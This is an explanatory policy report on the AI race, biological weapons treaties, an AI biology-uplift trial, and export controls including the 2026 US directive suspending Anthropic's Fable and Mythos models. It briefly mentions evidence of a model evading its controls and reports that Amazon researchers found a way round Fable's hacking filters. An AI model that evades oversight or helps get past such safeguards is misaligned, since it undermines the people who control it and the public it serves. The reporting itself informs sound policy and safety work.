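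Helping the leader stay ahead can make the race safer or more dangerous. Suppose the leader has a margin of 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so its safety level is 0.4. The Netherlands and Japan then stop selling some chipmaking machines to China, and the margin grows to 0.3. If enmity stays the same, safety rises to 0.6. If the restrictions also anger both sides enough to raise enmity to 0.75, safety goes back to 0.4, and if enmity reaches 1, safety falls to 0.3. These numbers are invented, but any policy that slows China raises safety only if the leader's margin grows proportionally more than enmity does and the leader uses the extra time for precautions.

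Middle powers could also change what the two rivals hope to win. AI Frontiers argues that a great power can hurt its own strategy by driving important partners to the other side or making them unwilling to accept its rules. If the UK, the EU, Japan and South Korea could all get good AI from several suppliers, being first would bring less power over them, and the rivals would have less reason to take risks to get there. Exclusive deals with one side would make winning more valuable.

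Testing can slow the race or speed it up. When AISI publishes evidence that a model evades its controls, both governments have more reason to fear a catastrophe, which makes a pause more attractive. But a report that a Chinese model has nearly caught up may give the Americans a reason to hurry. Withholding such reports would probably achieve little, because Washington and Beijing would try to measure the gap anyway. AISI could still do more good by showing both governments the same evidence of danger than by ranking their models.

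A middle power could also help the leader keep a promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The host would need to be technically capable, trusted by China and willing to defy Washington in a crisis. Britain has much of the expertise, but it is a close military and intelligence ally of the United States, so Beijing would probably doubt its independence. The host would also take on a risk, because a data centre important enough to guarantee American restraint would be an obvious target in a war.

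## Biological weapons and AI

A state that leads in AI can keep its best models to itself and choose whom to use them against. Biological weapons are harder to aim. Some agents, such as anthrax, harm only the people exposed to them, but a contagious disease spreads from person to person, and no army could keep it inside an enemy's borders. Covid-19 reached almost every country within a few months.

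Most governments would have little use for a contagious weapon, because it would endanger their own people. A government might still want one if it had a vaccine ready, or as a last means of retaliation. A small group that wanted to kill as many people as possible might not care where the disease spread. Each additional group able to start an epidemic is as dangerous as the first, unlike in the AI race, where the company in tenth place has almost no effect.

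Small groups have mostly failed in their attempts to use biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and some trained scientists, and it tried repeatedly to use biological agents in the early 1990s, apparently without killing anyone. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. A lack of practical skill seems to have protected the public, so it matters a great deal whether AI can supply that skill.

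### What the 1972 treaty bans

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, banned making or keeping them. Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The article also bans equipment designed to deliver them as weapons. Article II requires members to destroy any such agents or equipment they already have, or convert them to peaceful use.

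The ban on biological weapons is hard to verify because it depends on purpose. A laboratory may keep a deadly bacterium to test a vaccine but not to arm a bomb, and the flasks look the same in both cases. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but a biological programme can grow a large stock from a small sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive.

The Biological Weapons Convention lacks inspections partly for political reasons. The treaty grew out of a British proposal of 1968. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Western governments, which thought germs had little military value, settled for a treaty without inspections. In the 1990s, members began negotiating a protocol to add them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets, and the talks stopped.

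A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Otherwise, governments rely on yearly declarations about laboratories, outbreaks and defence research, and nobody checks whether these are true. In its annual report on arms control compliance, the US State Department (2025) counted a little over 110 declarations in 2024, though the convention has more than 180 members.

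Few countries have acquired biological weapons. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, gives the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) much of the credit. The treaty's effect is hard to separate from that of the weapons' limited usefulness to armies.

### The Soviet programme

President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and ordered the destruction of its stocks. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

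Many scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were competing with an American one. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he had thought Nixon's 1969 announcement ending the US programme was a trick. He changed his mind only in December 1991, about 20 years after that programme had ended, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of ongoing work.

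The Soviet programme probably had causes other than suspicion. Scientists had promoted it to Leonid Brezhnev as a way to catch up with the West in genetics, and it brought them money and status. Some leaders may simply have wanted a weapon that their rival had given up. Inspections would have removed one argument for the programme but might not have ended it.

Secrecy also made accidents hard to explain. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak, but some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The argument lasted until the early 1990s, when a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson mapped the victims' movements and found that nearly all had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site.

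Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described his work. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow, and Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. The three countries agreed to visit one another's laboratories, but Russia never opened its main military ones and the arrangement collapsed within a few years. The US State Department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and has continued to develop it. It cites expensive renovations at a defence ministry institute in Sergiyev Posad that once worked on viruses as weapons.

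### Current accusations

The State Department's April 2025 report accuses four countries, with very different degrees of confidence.

| Country | American finding | The country's position |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Denies it and says the Americans offer no conclusive evidence |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Says it opposes biological weapons and has none |
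| Iran | Has not given up its intention to research agents for offensive purposes | Says it has carried out only defensive studies |
| China | Had a programme until at least the late 1980s, may not have destroyed all of it, and does toxin research with possible military uses | Says it has never had biological weapons |

The Russian reply in the table comes from the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, which quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman dismissing the 2021 edition as "information noise".

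The public version of the American report gives many conclusions but little evidence, and outsiders can't see the classified material. The American record also gives some reason for caution. An edition from 2005 named Cuba and Syria as well, according to the Arms Control Association, and before invading Iraq in 2003 the United States described mobile germ factories that turned out not to exist. The case against Russia is the strongest of the four, because Moscow has admitted to the Soviet programme and has never shown that it ended. The finding on China is much weaker, because it is a concern about research and not a claim that China has an offensive programme now.

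Russia, in turn, accuses the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine. In 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate, but only China voted with it, while the United States, Britain and France voted against. In June 2026, the US director of national intelligence released material on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries (RFE/RL, *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*). *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the release as confirmation of the accusation. Paying for research on dangerous germs is not evidence of a weapon, and the American programme in Ukraine was originally set up to secure Soviet-era collections and detect outbreaks.

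### When defence looks like attack

Defensive research can cause the same alarm as a weapons programme because much of the work is the same. Scientists need the germ to test a vaccine against it. To learn what an enemy could build, they may have to build some of it themselves. In September 2001, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly done this, building a small production plant and a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered the projects defensive and legal, but they would surely have judged the same work differently if they had found it in Russia.

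The security dilemma is therefore especially bad in biology. The US State Department says it struggles to tell some of Iran's permitted public health and defence work from work the treaty forbids. Even an ordinary accident can look suspicious when a government has a history of hiding things. An employee of a Russian plague institute died in the autumn of 2026, and officials gave conflicting accounts of the death, according to the Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia’s anti-plague laboratory* (2026). After Sverdlovsk, other governments have little reason to trust Moscow's explanations, though the death doesn't show that anyone was working on a weapon.

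Biodefence work can also create a danger at home by giving more people access to deadly material. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a later scientific review found the laboratory evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested.

Some kinds of biological defence alarm other countries less than others. Better ventilation, masks and wastewater monitoring protect people without anyone making a more dangerous germ. Secretly vaccinating an army against a disease that has disappeared would look much more suspicious. Governments can reduce suspicion by publishing their research and inviting foreign scientists to visit, though this may also show an enemy which diseases they are least prepared for.

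### Talks on strengthening the treaty

Since the Biological Weapons Convention's 2022 review conference, a working group has been trying to agree on ways to strengthen the treaty, which requires every member's consent. By the end of its August 2026 session, negotiators had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft formally or informally, according to CBW Events. These agreements are provisional, because no country has to stand by any part of the draft until every member accepts the whole.

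The draft would create a body to advise on science, another to promote cooperation, and a group to continue discussing compliance and verification, but there would still be no inspectors.

Russia and Iran have objected most often in recent sessions. Countries that want to buy biological equipment also have an old dispute with exporters that want to keep the right to refuse, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists this among the issues still deeply contested. Washington objected to letting donors that aren't members of the treaty, such as the EU, pay into a cooperation fund, and the Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute by itself if the EU couldn't.

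The American position on verification is unclear. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN that his administration would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". As The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* pointed out, this seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition. Fluegel's *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025) urged other members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. AI could compare a country's declarations with satellite images, trade records and scientific papers and flag inconsistencies, but it couldn't show what happens inside a closed laboratory. In August 2026, the American delegation was still raising questions about whether verification should be legally binding.

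The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. In a video message, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged members to agree on the report that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Italy's ambassador had warned in August that the process could collapse without a deal. The next review conference is in 2027 and the one after that in 2032, so failure could set the treaty back at least five years.

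### What AI adds

AI could help people make biological weapons in two ways. A chatbot might guide a beginner through work that normally takes years of training, and more specialised models might help an expert design a new one. Researchers have already used AI to design viruses that infect only bacteria.

AISI found that models can beat PhD-level experts at answering questions about laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such answers help beginners in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They were randomly assigned to two groups, with 76 using the internet alone and 77 using the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Both groups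 attempted five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the people judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

Only four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three central tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), but chance could explain that difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

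So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When they combined all five tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

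Even a small effect from AI could matter if enough people tried to make a biological weapon. Suppose 100 groups each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making one in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeded would be about 9.5 per cent. If AI made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, and success at a laboratory exercise does not show that a group could make a weapon.

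The trial made the work easier than it would be in reality, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project. But the models are now more than a year old, and many participants used them poorly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. The result is fairly reassuring about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models and hardly any evidence about trained biologists.

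For newer models, the public mostly has to rely on what developers report. Anthropic has one threshold for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI began applying stricter biological safeguards in July 2025 as a precaution, without firm evidence that its model could help a beginner cause severe harm.

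The second International AI Safety Report, written by Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts and published in February 2026, says that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. It adds that it is difficult to judge how much the need for materials and equipment still hinders them. Safeguards work best on models that a company runs itself, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove them.

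NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* suggested in September 2026 that perceptions of AI's abilities may drive the risk of biological weapons more than the abilities themselves. If Russian or Chinese officials believed that American AI could design new weapons, they might revive or expand their own programmes, much as Soviet officials justified theirs by citing an American programme that had ended. NTI wanted Trump and Xi Jinping to start work on the problem at their summit. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) dismissed calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons as disconnected from reality. The history of the Biological Weapons Convention supports some of that scepticism, because a ban on using AI for biological weapons would be at least as hard to verify as the existing ban on the weapons.

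### Mirror life

Scientists have had more success in agreeing not to make mirror life. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things consistently use the same form of each. Mirror bacteria would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to mirror bacteria. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to recognise them. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants across the world, with no way to recall them.

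In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, set out this danger in the journal *Science*. They asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to support such work, unless strong new evidence showed that it was safe. They thought making them would take at least a decade. They wanted research on mirror molecules to continue, because these could become longer-lasting medicines. Scientists have since argued over which steps towards a mirror cell should be off limits.

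Restraint on mirror bacteria was easier to agree on than a pause in AI would be, because they were a distant goal with no large industry behind them and would threaten the country that made them as much as any other. This is close to Safe Harmony, the outcome in the race model by Roussel and colleagues where both sides hold back because going ahead looks suicidal.

The scientists' agreement has no legal force, however. The Biological Weapons Convention would cover mirror bacteria made as a weapon, since it applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production". The convention wouldn't stop a laboratory from making them out of curiosity, so for now preventing that depends on universities, funders and national governments.

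## How governments cut others off from AI and biotechnology

Governments can seldom stop a foreign company or laboratory from doing something they dislike, but they can often withhold something it needs. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain when this gives a state power over others. Networks that carry money, data and goods tend to grow around a few hubs with far more connections than other points in the network. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard could see every cell.

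A state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub. Farrell and Newman's main examples are the internet and the messaging system that banks use to arrange payments. The United States and its allies could monitor the messaging system and exclude Iranian banks from it. On the internet, the United States could collect data from American companies without asking its allies, but it had no domestic institutions for making those companies cut off another country.

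Other scholars, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, expected this kind of power to fade because dependence is mutual and new hubs appear. Both views can be right over different periods, because a hub gives a state power only until its customers find alternatives. The time they need therefore matters as much as the size of the initial shock.

A company that runs a closed AI model is a hub in this sense, because it can refuse or record any request from abroad. An open-weight model has no such hub, because people can download it and run it on their own computers.

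### What export control law allows

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer, the law may treat this as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export", even though the technology has not left the country.

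American rules also apply to some products made abroad. A Japanese machine generally needs an American licence if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few destinations. The foreign direct product rule also covers some goods with no American parts, if a factory made them using American technology or equipment.

The United States used this rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC relied on American machines, so in September it stopped making Huawei's chips in Taiwan. Huawei's revenue fell by almost 30 per cent in 2021, and the company didn't release a phone with an advanced Chinese-made replacement chip until August 2023. Even then, the new chip was well behind TSMC's best.

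The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually publishes its export rules, but it can also write privately to a single company to say that certain exports now need a licence. According to Just Security, BIS has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. One in April 2025 stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there without a licence, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion.

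### The directive of June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, used the same kind of letter against an AI model. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April and given it to about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The countries included Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was also due to join, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

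On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round the filters. At least five other companies also called the government. The next morning, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions.

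The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, from using either version without a licence. The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone, including Americans, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

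### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote the letter. His department feared that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia and help them carry out cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). An official told Axios that the government wanted to be sure its security agencies had strong enough defences before a model as capable as Mythos came out. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" about the release.

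Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and gave users nothing dangerous that they couldn't get elsewhere. It argued that if the government withdrew every model with a weakness like this, no company could release a new one. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic tested other models on the flaws described in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. Fable had also written code to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

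Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, also told Axios that the government had overreacted, though Anthropic had shown her the report. The government has published no evidence to the contrary. No other agencies reviewed its order, and the head of BIS told Congress that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports other reactions. Some saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought the company had brought the order on itself by repeatedly describing its product as a kind of weapon. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, found it absurd to ban Britons from using American models while favouring the sale of advanced chips to China.

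### How allies reacted

The directive treated Britain the same as China. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption and heard that there was "zero chance" of one. The British government denied that Starmer had sought one, according to *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026).

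Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian in France three days after the order. French president Emmanuel Macron urged the US government not to keep the best AI for itself, Newsday (2026) reported. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government kept switching off access. He discussed possible solutions with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

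Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that the G7 leaders considered letting selected "trusted partners" use the US models. The partners could have been countries or companies, and most of the talks were with Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. But the summit didn't address the use of American and Chinese technology in the other members' jurisdictions, according to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026).

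In the EU, the order strengthened the position of people who already wanted to depend less on American technology. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that it confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch". Some European lawmakers used the same phrase when they argued that the EU needed its own AI.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June, a letter from Lutnick let approved organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), left the ban on Fable in place. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were approved. French government agencies therefore still couldn't use Mythos 5, though a French engineer at an approved American company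 could.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

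Anthropic says it promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious ways round those safeguards, and computing power for government research. It also promised to work on a common safety standard for the industry. The company says a new filter now blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It says it was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners abroad when the controls ended.

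### Was access to a model an export?

This was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its legal basis had at least two weaknesses.

A foreign customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software didn't count as an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have that power.

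The ban was also too broad. One of the two provisions Lutnick relied on concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but he applied it to every other country too, including Canada. The other provision allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a defence the government might offer, that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology because it makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule leaves out finished programs, even though engineers can work backwards from them to something like their source code. This comparison makes the government's argument look weak, though no court had tested it.

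Members of Congress questioned the new use of export controls in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 23 June, a Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### How exposed the allies are

The June directive showed that an alliance with the United States doesn't guarantee access to American AI. The directive was a single letter, and it took effect within hours, even for foreign organisations that were using the model to defend their own networks. Its doubtful legal basis didn't protect these organisations, because a company threatened with criminal charges will usually comply before it challenges the order.

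The directive is much weaker evidence of how much harm a long cut-off would do. Fable had been public for only three days, so few people could have depended on it. Anthropic's other models kept working, and many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. A hospital that lost every American model for a year would be in a very different position. The case also didn't test coercion, because Washington wasn't demanding anything from its allies.

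Americans lost access too, which gave the US government a strong reason to settle quickly. Allies may not have that protection next time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify which staff are foreign nationals and which systems use the most advanced models. If AI companies learn to separate users by nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without hurting many American customers and keep the ban in place for longer.

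The settlement may also let Washington learn more. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help detect misuse, and has now promised to report malicious activity to the US government. There is no public evidence that officials read ordinary foreign customers' requests. But Farrell and Newman would expect a state in this sort of position to gather information, even while access continues.

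### The voluntary framework

On 2 June, ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It calls for secret tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise compulsory licensing.

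After the action against Anthropic, companies found it harder to refuse government requests. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Officials approved a general release about two weeks later. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Center is a progressive think tank that firmly opposes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

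The government reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in October whether the framework prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters to the UK because AISI helped test Fable's safeguards before its release. If Washington stopped such sharing, the UK would learn about a dangerous new model at the same time as everyone else.

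### Chips and the data centres that rent them out

Chip controls have lasted much longer. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips to stay within the limits, and the US government tightened them a year later. In December 2025, however, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much better chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

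Four years after the first controls, China has only partly replaced the chips they cut off. Its developers have kept their models close to the best American ones by using their chips efficiently and by renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which the original rules mostly allowed.

A new American rule aims to close off Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. From 19 November 2026, it requires a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). The licence applies to the chips, which are plainly goods, so the rule seems to avoid some of the legal trouble over access to Fable. Data-centre owners outside both countries will bear part of the cost if they lose Chinese tenants.

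It is too early to know how quickly Chinese companies will adapt. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Such a delay would also affect middle powers that rely on Chinese open-weight models as an alternative to American ones.

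Middle powers have come close to facing chip limits too. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. The UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and ten EU members were in the most trusted group. The other 17 EU members, including Poland and Portugal, would have faced caps on advanced chip imports. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before the caps took effect.

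### Rare earths

China has learned to use the same methods. According to Foreign Affairs' summary of a later essay by Farrell and Newman, they argue that the United States is now discovering what it is like to have these methods used against it.

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, missiles and factory machines. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began to require licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

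China required export licences for every country, including those that had nothing to do with the tariffs. In May, its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan, and European parts makers shut some production lines. Applicants also had to give details about their products and customers, so Beijing could learn about foreign supply chains while it held up deliveries.

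In October 2025, China announced rules modelled on America's foreign direct product rule. A company outside China would have needed a Chinese licence to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Three weeks later, Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year, and its hold over rare earth supplies helped it get the United States to suspend a new rule that extended the US trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it.

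Substitutes for rare earths take far longer to develop. After China halted shipments in 2010, Japan financed an Australian mining company, built up stocks and found ways to use less of the metals. More than a decade later, China still supplied about 60 per cent of Japan's rare earths, down from around 90 per cent.

### The Nexperia dispute

The blacklist rule had already contributed to a crisis in the Netherlands. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into nearly every car. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the American blacklist since December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 the rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

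The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions. It said it feared the company's Chinese chief executive would move technology and production out of Europe. A Dutch court then suspended him. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to remove him to get an exemption from the blacklist.

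China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. The company made most of its silicon wafers in Hamburg and near Manchester, but it sent about 70 per cent of its output to China for cutting, packaging and testing. Each side therefore controlled a step that the other needed. Nexperia's Dutch management stopped sending wafers to the Chinese plant, and carmakers began to run short. Honda halted production at a factory in Mexico, and German manufacturers warned that they might have to do the same.

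Other companies make similar chips, but a carmaker has to test a new part before relying on it, which can take months. China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it, but the two halves of Nexperia remained in dispute. Much of the harm fell on carmakers and their workers in countries that had taken no part in the decision.

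### Contracts and genes

The main American measure in biotechnology, the BIOSECURE Act, is much milder. It became law in December 2025 and bars federal agencies from buying equipment or services from Chinese biotechnology companies that the government considers a security risk. It also bars agencies from signing contracts with a company that would use those suppliers to do the work.

An earlier draft named five companies, including WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics. Congress removed the names and gave the White House budget office a year to produce a list. Many existing contracts can continue for five years after a supplier is added to the list, because a drug company may need that long to move production.

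The bill did WuXi AppTec some harm even before it passed, and in December 2024 the company agreed to sell its cell and gene therapy business in the United States and Britain. But WuXi Biologics kept winning American clients in 2025, which suggests that many drug companies either expected a mild law or had no equally good alternative. If the list is long, small American and European companies will probably suffer most, because they have no factories of their own and little money to switch suppliers.

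China's main restriction in biotechnology is on genetic material and data. Under rules that took effect in 2019, foreign organisations need a Chinese partner to collect human genetic samples in China or send them abroad, and usually must also get government approval or formally notify the government. More detailed rules from 2023 require a security review before some data leaves the country, including gene sequences from more than 500 people.

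China had enforced older versions of these rules against research with Britain. In 2015, it penalised the genetics company BGI and a Shanghai hospital for working with the University of Oxford without permission, and ordered them to destroy genetic material and data that had not yet left the country. Since April 2025, the United States has banned many commercial transfers to China of genetic data on more than 100 Americans.

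Researchers outside China can partly replace Chinese genetic data with data from other countries. Britain has sequenced the genomes of about half a million volunteers, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also have large collections. But the British volunteers are overwhelmingly of European descent, so their data is less useful for finding gene variants that are common in China and rare in Europe. The restrictions can also harm patients of Chinese descent, wherever they live, because a drug company that can't study those variants may miss a treatment or side effect that matters mainly to them.

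## Trading alliance and supply-chain bottlenecks for access to AI

An ally that fears losing access to American AI can try to ensure that a cut-off would also hurt the United States. It joins an American-led supply chain, provides something the United States can't easily get elsewhere, and asks for dependable access to chips and models in return. The Netherlands can offer chipmaking machines, and South Korea memory chips. Other countries have minerals, factories, land or electricity.

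### Why the United States might agree

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks advanced AI multiplies the productivity of a country's existing factories, laboratories and armed forces, so countries with more of these benefit more. He argues that, in a close contest with China, the United States would trade access to AI for the added capacity of allies with large industrial bases.

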